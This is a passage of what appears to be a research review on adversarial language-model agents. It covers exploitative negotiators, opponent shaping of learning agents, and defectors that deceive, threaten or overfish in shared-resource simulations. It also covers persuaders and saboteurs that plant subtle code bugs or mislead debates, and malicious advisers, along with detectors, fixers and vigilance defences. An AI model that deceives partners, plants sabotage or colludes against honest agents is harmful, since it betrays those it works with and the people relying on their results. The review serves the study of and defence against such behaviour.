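| 1 | 11.4% | 90% |
| 3 | 35.4% | 99% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% |

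Long and colleagues also tested buyers that displayed the same emotion throughout. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded most to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek sellers to sadness and fear. Gemini sellers hardly responded to any constant emotion, so testing only constant emotions would have made them look robust, but the evolved buyers still got better prices from them.

Some of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers tested the evolved policies against the same sellers they had used in the search and reported results for the best-performing search settings. A discount is also weaker evidence of exploitation than the losses in Wang and colleagues' games, because a deal counted only if it covered the seller's cost.

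Long and colleagues also report that their method taught *sellers* to manipulate, for instance by inventing deadlines and exaggerating demand. But the search changed only the buyers' emotions. The sellers may have been responding to those emotions, or may have used these tactics anyway.

### Do the attacks work on other agents?

An opponent trained against one agent may learn that agent's peculiar weaknesses, or it may simply become a better negotiator. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found evidence of the second. They trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters against a fixed seller, using 802 real products. For each possible deal, the buyer's reward was its share of the surplus:

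(buyer's budget − price) / (buyer's budget − seller's cost)

The software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not profit from the kind of mistake that GPT-OSS-120B made. At first, the buyer opened with offers close to its budget. It soon learned to start much lower, but many negotiations then ended in deadlock. With more training, it learned to support its low offers with persuasive arguments and to concede enough to get a deal.

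The trained buyer captured more surplus than models over ten times its size. It also did well against stronger sellers it had not trained against, and against sellers instructed to be hostile. Much of what it learned was therefore general skill. This fits the earlier evidence that low opening offers and firmness win price negotiations.

Persuasion skills learned against one model can also work on others. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes training a model with 3 billion parameters to persuade one particular Llama model. The trained model also became better at persuading Mistral and Qwen models, though it remained less persuasive than the leading models of the time.

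An optimised opponent's profit reflects its own skill as well as its target's weakness. Running the same search against several targets helps separate the two. When Wang and colleagues did this in the bargaining game, their attacker gained 44.5 points against GPT-OSS-120B and 18.9 against GPT-5.2, a difference that the attacker's own skill can't explain.

An attack that works on only one model can still be worth developing. As Foster points out, many users may delegate decisions to the same model, so an opponent that learns patterns in the model's behaviour from one agent can exploit them in the others. An attacker could spread the $300 cost of training against GPT-5 nano over every agent that runs on it.

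### Exploiting a language model as it learns

All of these targets were frozen. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) studied victims that were still learning, as Lu and colleagues had done with small networks. Its method, ShapeLLM, trains one language model (the shaper) to influence what another learns. Both models were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters.

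The models played a prisoner's dilemma that differs from the usual one only in giving a lone defector 4 points instead of 5. They played five consecutive games of 20 rounds each, and after each game the victim updated its weights to increase its reward. The shaper updated its weights only after all five games, to increase its total reward across them. It could therefore learn to give up points early if this made the victim easier to exploit later. Its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which allowed it to track changes in the victim's behaviour.

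Two ordinary learners playing each other learned to always defect, and each earned 1 point a round. Against a shaper, the ordinary learner earned 0.10 points a round and the shaper earned 3.96, almost the maximum. The ordinary learner kept cooperating even though the shaper nearly always defected, and it could have earned at least 1 point a round by defecting too. During training, the shaper first cooperated much less, then held its cooperation rate steady for a while, which kept the ordinary learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced the rate almost to zero.

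The shaper earned at least 3.95 points a round whether the victim initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, so the result did not depend on an unusually trusting victim. Extra information alone did not explain it either, because both players still ended up with 1 point when an ordinary learner received a count of the outcomes so far in each game.

Shaping can also benefit the partner. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 points to 6, the shaper led its partner to cooperate and cooperated in return. The partner then earned 2.86 points a round instead of 1.

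These experiments show that an extreme result from small networks can recur in language models, at least in small ones that give one-word replies. Deployed agents normally have fixed weights. But if a company regularly retrains its purchasing agent on past negotiations, its suppliers influence the training data, and a supplier could make concessions now to teach the agent habits that the supplier can exploit later.

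## One defector in a group sharing a resource

In a two-player game, an agent can respond to defection by withdrawing its own cooperation. This is harder in a group that shares a resource, because taking more in retaliation also hurts the members who did not defect.

### A lake with one greedy fisher

Most of the experiments build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately choose how much to catch, then learn what everyone caught and discuss it in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. A game lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions, about a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

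The table shows a lake shared by four agents. In the restrained group, each agent takes 10 tons a month. In the other group, three agents take 10 tons each and one takes 25.

| Month | Restrained group: stock | Catch | Left | Group with one overfisher: stock | Catch | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
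| 4 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The restrained group can keep fishing at this rate forever, while the other group empties the lake in the fourth month because the fish it takes beyond the sustainable catch can no longer reproduce.

A full lake can replace a catch of 50 tons a month. If the other three agents take 10 tons each, the fourth could take 20 every month without shrinking the stock. If it took 21, the lake would be empty in the sixth month.

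Overfishing reduces the greedy agent's own catch here. At 25 tons a month, it catches at most 100 tons before the fish run out. Over 12 months, it would have caught 120 tons by fishing as little as the others, and 240 by taking 20 tons a month. A competent exploiter would therefore leave the lake full, and researchers who checked only for collapse would miss the exploitation.

The victims could prevent the collapse by catching less to offset the greedy agent's catch. If they each took 8 tons a month from the start, the monthly total would be 49 tons and the lake would stay full. Each would catch 96 tons over the year, instead of 30 plus a share of the last 30. But they would have to react quickly. If they waited until the third month, the three of them together could take only 10 tons without shrinking the stock further, and from the fourth month the greedy agent's catch alone would shrink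 it. Compensating would also let the greedy agent keep catching 300 tons a year, so it would have no reason to stop.

### Six kinds of defector

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) made one agent uncooperative in GovSim groups of four. They tested six kinds of behaviour, listed here from fastest to slowest collapse in fishery games played by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Behaviour | What the defector does |
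|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Takes a lot early, so that the others have to accept what is left |
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its fair share |
| Threat | Threatens to empty the lake if anyone opposes its demands |
| Panic buying | Overfishes for fear that others will do so first |
| Strategic deception | Promises restraint while planning to overfish |
| Punishment | Overfishes to hurt agents that break a rule, even at its own expense |

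Before the game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes five plans for the defector, each with a message and a catch for each of the 12 rounds. It discards any that break the rules or don't fit the behaviour. It scores the rest on how faithful, profitable, persuasive and hard to detect they are, and gives the defector the best one as its instructions. After each round, Claude revises the plan for the remaining rounds based on what has happened.

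This preparation made the defector more destructive. A single plan, with no selection or revision, cut the researchers' composite score for the group's health from 100 to 51. The full procedure cut it to 16.

The main results average all six behaviours.

| Model | Cooperative groups lasting 12 rounds | Average rounds survived | Groups with a defector lasting 12 rounds | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
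| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 12.0 | 20% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 12.0 | 0% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 10.0 | 0% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 8.0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 6.7 | 20% | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 |

The GPT groups never failed without a defector and usually failed with one, typically within seven rounds. The Mistral 7B groups collapsed in the first round with or without a defector.

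The lake lasted longer under deception than under open greed because the deceptive agent depleted it more gradually. Punishment did the least damage, since the agent starts overfishing only if another agent breaks its rule. In one published plan, the agent takes at most 8 units a round for six rounds and warns that if another agent takes more, it will take 40 a round for the rest of the game. If it did this while the others kept taking 8 each, it would empty a full lake within three rounds. This resembles the grim strategy from the prisoner's dilemma, except that the punishment also harms two agents that followed the rule.

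### What the collapses show

These results show that a determined defector can ruin a group. They are weaker evidence of how gullible the other members are, because the catches alone explain much of the damage. Three fully informed agents that kept taking 10 tons each would lose the lake's fish just as quickly as three deceived ones.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues also told some defectors to be destructive. They instructed the greedy agent to deplete the resource as quickly as possible and to be openly selfish. Its best-scoring plan takes 25 units a round for five rounds, then 18, then 2, a total of 145. Taking 20 a round would have given it 240 if the others had kept to 10.

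The defectors probably ended up poorer than they would have been in a cooperative group. With a defector in the group, GPT-5-mini agents averaged 55 units, down from 120 without one. If the three victims caught about the same amount, the reported inequality implies roughly 100 units for the defector and 40 for each victim. By this estimate, the defector got more than its partners but less than the average agent in a cooperative group, so defecting was closer to sabotage than to profitable exploitation.

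An agent taking 25 tons a month would need four months to ruin a lake shared with three restrained partners, but the Llama 3.3 70B groups lasted only two months on average. Either the defectors took much more than 25 tons or their partners overfished too. The study did not include a silent defector with the same catches, so it is unclear how much the lies and threats added to the damage.

The victims' losses still count as exploitation if the victims could see the catches and failed to respond. GovSim's standard rules let agents see each other's catches. The punishment plan is a response to another agent's catch of 15, which suggests that agents could see catches here too.

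### Spotting the defector

Kulshreshtha and colleagues then gave another language model the task description and the group's conversation, and asked it to name the uncooperative agent or answer "None". They compared two prompts. One, adapted from earlier work called PsySafe, lists 12 warning signs, such as flattery, deceit and a lack of remorse. The other is a question about whether anyone is acting uncooperatively.

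The simpler prompt worked better. The researchers say this is because it was designed for shared resources, but both prompts came with the same description of the task. The list of personality traits may have distracted the model from noticing who was taking too much. With either prompt, the model easily identified threats and open greed but mostly missed deception and panic buying.

The accuracy figures measure only how often the detector named the real defector. They don't measure how often it would accuse someone in a group with no defector, which matters if an accusation leads to punishment. The researchers also didn't test whether a correct accusation would have saved the lake.

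A deceptive agent is most convincing in conversation. If catches are public, a short program could compare each agent's catch with what it promised, without anyone having to judge the agent's character. This would not help in a market or workplace where agents can hide what they take.

### Collapse without an adversary

Many groups of agents fail to sustain a shared resource even without a defector. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and most never kept a resource going for 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53% of games. Poor foresight was part of the problem. When the researchers told each agent how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink, groups survived four months longer on average. Removing discussions between agents increased overuse by about a fifth.

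In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished for three months before a greedy fifth agent joined. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and did not know what the others had agreed. The share of groups that survived fell from 53% to 33%. With 15 games in each condition, that is a difference of only three games, but the average catch per agent also fell by almost half, from 66 to 35. In one game, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it. Conversation can therefore restrain a greedy agent that is open to persuasion, but a defector ordered to keep overfishing may ignore it.

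How badly one defector hurts a group also depends on the rules. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a resource from which agents take a fraction of the current stock instead of a fixed amount. A defector takes twice the fraction that a cooperator does. With one permanent defector among four agents, everyone becomes poorer, but the paper's regrowth formula implies that the stock settles at about 44% of its maximum and never collapses.

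A lone defector does even less damage in a public goods game. In the version that Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to contribute. The researchers multiply the contributions by 1.6 and divide the total equally among the group. If all seven agents are in one group and contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens. If one contributes nothing, it gets 47.4 and the other six get 27.4, which is still more than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed.

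The greater danger is that others copy the defector. Willis and colleagues simulated users who copy whichever model and attitude, selfish or collective, earns more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over, and in the public goods game these groups achieved only 4% of the possible gain in welfare, compared with 65% for groups of four. The agents saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not single out a defector.

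### Punishing a free-rider

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Each token a member spends on punishment takes three from the target. A free-rider among six full contributors gains 15.4 tokens by not contributing, but would lose 18 if each contributor spent one token to punish it.

The models rarely used punishment this way. People in a comparable experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the models gave between 0 and 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B gave almost entirely rewards and still contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did. Because these groups had few free-riders, their success does not show that rewards would stop a determined free-rider. OpenAI's o1-mini often free-rode without being instructed to be selfish, contributing 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time.

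Punishment can also fall on cooperative agents. In the public goods game of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding punishment slightly reduced contributions, and agents that contributed more received more punishment. This would help an adversary, since the group would be penalising its most cooperative members.

Agreed limits look more promising. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents sharing a fishery voted each round on a rule for it and could pay to punish one another. Without information about who was doing well, groups that voted lasted 27 rounds on average, compared with 16 for groups that didn't. Information about successful peers sometimes made selfish groups less stable, perhaps because agents learned to copy whoever was overfishing. *Reputation as a Solution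 to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) reports that having agents track one another's reputations also prevents collapse.

### Voting against a defector, or voting it out

Groups of language models are good at avoiding greedy leaders. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026) added elections to GovSim. Candidates ranged from altruistic to "competitive", meaning they aimed to do well at the group's expense. Competitive candidates often received no votes.

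Candidates who lost the election could still fish. Two of the conditions differ only in whether one of the four candidates is competitive or cares about the group. In games with eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, 9 of 10 groups survived without the competitive candidate and 5 of 10 survived with it. The competitive candidate caught 11.5 units a round, more than twice as much as the candidates that cared about the group. In games with 20 GPT-4.1 agents, it made no clear difference: 9 of 10 groups survived with it and 8 of 10 without it. One competitive agent may do less damage in a larger group, but these games also used a different model.

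A group needs binding limits or the power to expel members to stop a defector that won't listen. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five agents fishing from a shared lake write laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and vote on them. An approved law could cap catches, impose penalties or remove a member. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% with lawmaking, though this could be chance given the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, lawmaking barely helped.

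The agents often proposed expulsion but almost never approved it. Laws whose preview named someone to be removed made up 17% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. However, these agents faced expulsion because there were too many agents to feed, and the group included no planted cheat. In a separate test, telling voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points. The proposed law met none of those conditions. The case against a defector with a public record of overfishing might meet all three, but Rehm did not test whether the agents would then vote to expel it.

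They would also have to decide early. In the scarce environment, all seven groups that first removed a member in rounds 1 to 3 survived without starvation, but only one of the six that waited until round 6 or later did. The early groups may have been healthier already, but the pattern fits the calculation for the lake, in which restraint by the others is no longer enough after three months.

An adversary can also misuse the power to expel members. Rehm varied when a removal clause in a conservation law would take effect. Voters approved the law 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would be removed at once, and 55% of the time when the removal lay in the future and the preview named nobody. Most voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it. A hostile member could exploit this by proposing a sensible catch limit with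 a clause that later removes a cooperative rival.

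## One saboteur or persuader in a team

When agents answer a question or write a program together, the honest members all work toward the correct result, while an adversary tries to keep them from reaching it. This adversary is harder to spot than one that overfishes, because overfishing shows up in the catch figures, whereas this one contributes an answer with reasons or a piece of code, just as the other members do.

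### How one persuader can win a vote

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question separately, then read each other's answers and arguments and may revise their own. After a set number of rounds, the group takes a majority vote. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) put an adversary into such debates. They gave it a wrong answer to defend and reminded it in every round to keep that answer, while the other agents could still revise theirs.

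Suppose a group of five has one persuader and four honest members, who all start with the right answer.

| | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the adversary's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 4 | 1 | Right |
| After one conversion | 3 | 2 | Right |
| After two conversions | 2 | 3 | Wrong |

Amayuelas and colleagues measure influence by the changes between the first and last votes in the group's accuracy and in the share of other members who agree with the adversary. In the example, the first conversion raises agreement from zero to 25% but doesn't change the result of the vote. The second raises agreement to 50% and makes the group's answer wrong. The second conversion may also be easier, since two agents are now arguing for the wrong answer to the members who haven't been converted.

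The adversary also has a vote. In a team of five that decides by majority, if one honest member starts with the adversary's answer, the adversary needs to persuade only one more. If two do, it wins without persuading anyone. Suppose each honest member has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, and all wrong votes go to the same answer. Without any discussion, five honest members would choose the right answer by majority vote 84% of the time, but four honest members and an adversary would do so only 65% of the time.

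*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, warns that a group's failure does not show that interaction between the agents caused it. In this example, the adversary's vote alone lowers the group's score by about 19 points. To isolate the effect of persuasion, researchers have to compare votes before and after the discussion, or count only the honest members' answers.

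### How much persuaders achieve

In the main experiments of Amayuelas and colleagues, two honest agents debated one adversary for three rounds, including the round of initial answers. All three agents ran on the same model. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, with 100 from each area. The table shows the range, across the four areas, of changes from the first round to the last.

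| Model | Group accuracy (points) | Agreement with the adversary (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −20 to −30 | +28 to +40 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12 to −25 | +33 to +43 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9 to −23 | +18 to +30 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −9 to −17 | +10 to +23 |
| GPT-4o | −6 to +9 | −10 to −5 |

GPT-4o agents agreed less with the adversary as the debate went on, while the other models agreed with it more. Longer debates did not help. Even with up to nine rounds on the questions about misconceptions, agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell from round to round by a similar proportion.

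Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report losses of the same size in *When collaboration fails*. A single persuader lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. They too found that extra agents or rounds were not a reliable defence.

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the persuaders from both studies with ones trained for the purpose. Three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B debated 400 difficult multiple-choice questions with one adversary. The researchers scored only the honest agents' answers, so the adversary could do harm only by persuading them.

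| Adversary | Honest agents' final answers that were right |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Small model with no training in persuasion | 61.0% |
| Method of Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% |
| Method of Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4% |
| Best trained persuader from earlier work | 42.8% |
| Trained persuader of Ju and colleagues | 25.4% |

As in the bargaining games, tests with an ordinary adversary revealed little about what an optimised one could do. The most successful persuader had 4 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the agents it misled. An agent is clearly exploited when the adversary leads it to abandon a correct answer it would have given alone.

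One of the three honest agents had a prompt that made it suggestible, which probably inflated the losses but can't explain most of them. Even if that agent had ended up wrong every time, the other two would have been right only 38% of the time on average.

More advanced models seem much harder to mislead. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had up to three members of a five-agent debate collude on the same wrong answer. A sixth agent, the orchestrator, read the final answers and made the decision, rather than leaving it to a vote. With GPT-4o in every role, one colluder overturned 14.8% of the answers that the group got right without an attack, and three overturned 28.3%. Three colluders out of five would have won every majority vote, so the orchestrator kept most of the correct answers by weighing what the agents said instead of counting their answers.

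With three colluders, the rate fell to 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% (two of 61 questions) for GPT-6 Astra. But nobody had trained these colluders to persuade, so a better persuader might do more damage.

Honest agents that started with the right answer rarely adopted a wrong one, with at most 3.26% doing so in any configuration. But an agent can help an adversary just by losing confidence. In one debate, both honest agents first gave the correct answer, *Avatar*. After three colluders argued for *Endgame*, one honest agent called the question inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous. The orchestrator then chose *Endgame*.

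### Faulty members in teams that divide the work

In many teams, each agent does a different part of the job. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, by making one agent in each faulty without telling the others. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, translating, and judging which of two texts was better.

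| Structure | How the agents communicate | Last agent to act | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each passes its work to the next | Tester | 23.7% |
| Flat | All talk to one another as equals | One of the equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchy | Some discuss the work and another oversees it | Judge or critic | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues think the hierarchies did best because the overseer sees several versions of the answer and can notice when one is wrong. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the paper's conclusion gives the hierarchies' losses as 12.1% and 9.2% for its two ways of introducing errors, which would make them no better than the flat teams.

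A faulty member did somewhat more damage when assigning work than when carrying it out. In one of the chains, the team solved 26.8% of the coding problems with a faulty programmer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. Occasionally a fault helped. In one conversation, an agent sent back a colleague's code after noticing an error that the researchers had inserted. The colleague fixed that error and an older mistake that neither agent had mentioned.

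Reviewing each other's work recovered most of the losses. One three-member chain normally solved 76.2% of the coding problems, but only 43.3% or 40.9% with a faulty programmer, depending on how the researchers introduced the errors. When the researchers told every member to challenge work that looked wrong and added an inspector to correct messages between members, the scores rose to 75.0% and 73.8%, respectively. The paper's claim that review can recover up to 96.4% of the loss comes from the first result.

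### A final corrector

The chains' shape may have had little to do with their weakness. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) point out that the tester in one chain could report on the code but not change it, so a faulty programmer still determined the final version.

They rebuilt this chain and instructed the programmer to write code with subtle faults. In a second version, they added a final "fixer" that read the tester's report and could rewrite the code. Work still passed in only one direction, and every role ran on the same model, so the fixer was no more capable than the saboteur. The table shows the share of 164 short programming problems that the team solved.

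| Model | Honest programmer, no fixer | Saboteur, no fixer | Saboteur, with fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 84.1% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8% | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.1% | 56.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.1% | 60.4% | 81.1% |

Without a fixer, larger models were generally more damaging saboteurs, because they were better at following the harmful instructions. The saboteur running on the largest Qwen model lowered its team's score by 53.7 points, or 88 problems. With a fixer, it lowered the score by only 0.6 points, or one problem, which suggests that a model able to plant a subtle bug can also find one.

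This held for small, self-contained problems with one saboteur in the middle of the chain. McAllister and colleagues expect subtle faults to be harder to find in large programs. They did not test a saboteur that adapted to the tester's reports, or one earlier in the chain that could corrupt the design the fixer relies on.

### Six faulty members out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, seem to show that a group can cope with far more than one saboteur. They borrowed the idea of Byzantine faults from computer networking, where a faulty machine may do anything, including sending different false messages to different partners. Classical methods guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of the machines are faulty, or at most two out of seven.

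Zheng and colleagues connected seven language-model agents in networks such as a chain, a tree and a star, and made six of them "malicious". The group still answered 70% to 90% of the maths questions correctly, depending on the network.

However, the "malicious" agents were copies of an older model, GPT-3.5, with an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful, step-by-step solution, and were not trying to mislead anyone. The honest agent was GPT-4o mini. For each task, the researchers picked ten questions on which they expected GPT-3.5 to do much worse.

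The weaker agents were often right at the start, when 63% to 71% of the seven agents' answers to the maths questions were correct. So even if the honest agent never made a mistake, the other six were right at least 57% of the time. In many cases, the group didn't have to overcome a wrong majority.

In a stricter test from the same paper, only one of the seven agents started with the right answer. The group then answered all ten questions correctly in every network, using a scheme that gives more weight to members with higher confidence scores. But here too, the faulty agents were simply running a weaker model and would adopt a better answer. When Ju and colleagues used the scheme to defend a debate against their trained persuader, the honest agents' accuracy rose only from 25.4% to 32.3%.

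Zheng and colleagues show that language models can do better than the classical limit when the faults are honest mistakes that can be recognised from the content of the messages. The limit still holds for faulty members that may do anything and cannot be recognised this way.

### Why some teams resist and others don't

The group's results depend heavily on whether an honest agent can check the answer itself. An agent that receives a wrong solution to a maths problem can redo the calculation. Zheng and colleagues also tested their groups on telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which can't be checked by calculation. On these requests, the results varied widely with the network. In a star, where all messages pass through one central agent, the group got 90% right with the honest agent at the centre and 10% with it at the edge. In maths, the same change made a difference of only 10 percentage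 points, or one question.

Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Code and maths are the easiest of their four tasks to check, yet a faulty member lowered performance by 22.6% in code and 9.9% in maths, compared with about 5% in translation and text evaluation. This is partly because one wrong line can make a whole program fail, while one bad phrase only makes a translation slightly worse. The result also shows that a checkable answer protects a team only if some member checks it and has the power to change it. McAllister and colleagues' chain had a tester all along, but sabotage stopped being worthwhile only when the fixer could act on the tester's report.

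Checking individual claims may not be enough if the adversary chooses which ones to present. *Lying with Truths* (2026) studies colluding agents that lead others to a false conclusion using only true pieces of information about real rumours. The attacks succeeded up to 74.4% of the time against proprietary models and 70.6% against open ones. They also deceived more than 60% of the judges relying on the victims' conclusions.

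The adversary's arguments also matter. A member that only states a wrong answer gives the others little reason to change theirs, and the weak agents in Zheng and colleagues' groups had no instructions to defend their mistakes. In Ju and colleagues' debates, a small model arguing for a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 8 points without persuasion training and by 43.5 points with the full method. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that models became much more persuasive when they shared their reasoning with the other agents.

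The same paper finds that models that reason before answering resist persuasion better, whereas *Lying with Truths* finds them easier to mislead. Both findings could be right, because reasoning helps an agent find the flaw in a bad argument but may also help it connect true fragments into the false story the adversary intended.

Persistence may itself make an agent more persuasive. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, all the agents were honest. Those that changed their peers' minds most were not the most accurate, and one of them was also the most stubborn. An adversary that never revises its answer has this advantage in every debate with agents that are open to correction.

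Finally, the order in which agents speak matters. A saboteur at the end of a chain doesn't have to persuade a later agent to accept its work, as one in the middle does. Speaking early can matter too. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, which pairs a lead agent with a misleading adviser, reports a "first mover effect" in their discussions.

Adding a final judge does not always protect a team. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one agent gives a true answer, another vigorously defends a false one, and a third decides between them. The judges were small open models, and they often chose the false answer with high confidence. A judge that cannot check the facts must rely on the arguments, whereas an agent fixing a program can test it against its description.

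Letting one agent make the final decision also makes that agent the best target. When Liu and colleagues made the orchestrator the adversary, it overturned every answer the group had previously got right, whatever the five debaters concluded. If a team's agents have different owners, who makes the final decision may therefore matter more than how many of the other agents are honest.

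## Telling good advice from manipulation

An agent that ignored all other agents could not be manipulated by them, but it would also miss corrections from honest ones. If a test includes only adversarial agents, an agent can get a perfect score by rejecting everything they say. Researchers therefore have to include both good advice and manipulation to find out whether an agent can tell them apart.

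### Judging the source and the content

People face the same problem whenever they learn from others. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for the mental abilities that protect people from being misinformed. Such vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide but still watch where everyone is going.

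A listener can judge the source of a message or its content. A reliable source knows the truth (competence) and intends to share it (benevolence). Both depend on the situation, as in the paper's example of a friend who is reliable about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. To judge the content, a listener checks whether the message fits what they already believe. If it doesn't, they have to trust either the source or their own beliefs less.

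The buyer in the bread sale could not check the seller's limit but knew that the seller wanted a high price, so it had to rely mostly on judging the source. The models that accepted the claim that scissors beat rock could have told it was false from its content, without knowing anything about their partner.

### Helpful and malicious advisers

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three kinds of task. In web navigation, the agent follows links between real websites to find a safe download of a video game, and fails if it reaches a virus. In online shopping, it picks the best of four listings, one of which is a scam. In code merging, it chooses among four proposed changes to a program, only one of which safely fixes a security flaw.

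A second model, GPT-5, advised the agent at every step. It was secretly either helpful or malicious, and the agent knew only that the suggestions came from an external adviser. In a separate test, Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step).

| Task | Success without advice | With malicious advice | With helpful advice | Rating of malicious advice | Rating of helpful advice |
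|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| Online shopping | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% | −0.48 | +0.65 |
| Code merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% | −0.32 | +0.92 |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% | −0.47 | +0.54 |

Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. In online shopping, the misled agents did slightly worse than chance.

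Malicious advice changed the agents' success rate more than helpful advice did because the rate had more room to fall than to rise. From 71.2%, it could fall by 71.2 points but rise by only 28.8. Malicious advice caused 57% of the greatest possible loss, while helpful advice produced 69% of the greatest possible gain. By this measure, the agents were somewhat more responsive to good advice, though still far too responsive to bad.

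One shopping task involved a classic 1969 car. The helpful adviser warned that a $40,000 convertible was suspiciously far below the market price. The malicious adviser presented the same low price as a bargain that would save the buyer at least $40,000. The agent could see all four prices, so it could notice that one listing was far too cheap without trusting either adviser.

The ratings suggest that the agents could have resisted the malicious adviser. All six models rated its choices below zero on average and the helpful adviser's above zero. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents could evaluate the advice but trusted it naively instead, perhaps because of their post-training. They used the ratings to build a "vigilance harness", a procedure that makes an agent take its own evaluation into account.

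However, an agent that can rate one action may still be unable to choose between several. In web navigation, even good advice received a rating of only +0.05, probably because every page about pirated games looks dangerous. An agent that has to click on something can't reject every link with a poor rating. Asking for a rating may also make a model examine advice more carefully than it otherwise would. The conclusion is more convincing for shopping and code, where the ratings of good and bad advice were more than a point apart.

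The study has only 24 tasks, with four in web navigation and ten in each of the other two areas. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate in web navigation fell from 75% to zero, the largest fall in the study, but this is a difference of only three tasks. The main result holds without the web navigation tasks, as malicious advice still lowers average success by 36 percentage points and helpful advice raises it by 28. In a further test on ten box-pushing puzzles, the effects were smaller, with malicious advice lowering success by 20 points and helpful advice raising it by 18.

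The adviser also knew the solution to every task, so the helpful adviser was unusually valuable and the malicious one knew which answer to argue against. A real adversary would often have to work out the right answer before steering anyone away from it.

Across the 18 combinations of model and task, doing well without advice did not reliably predict doing well under malicious advice.

### Separating judgement from stubbornness

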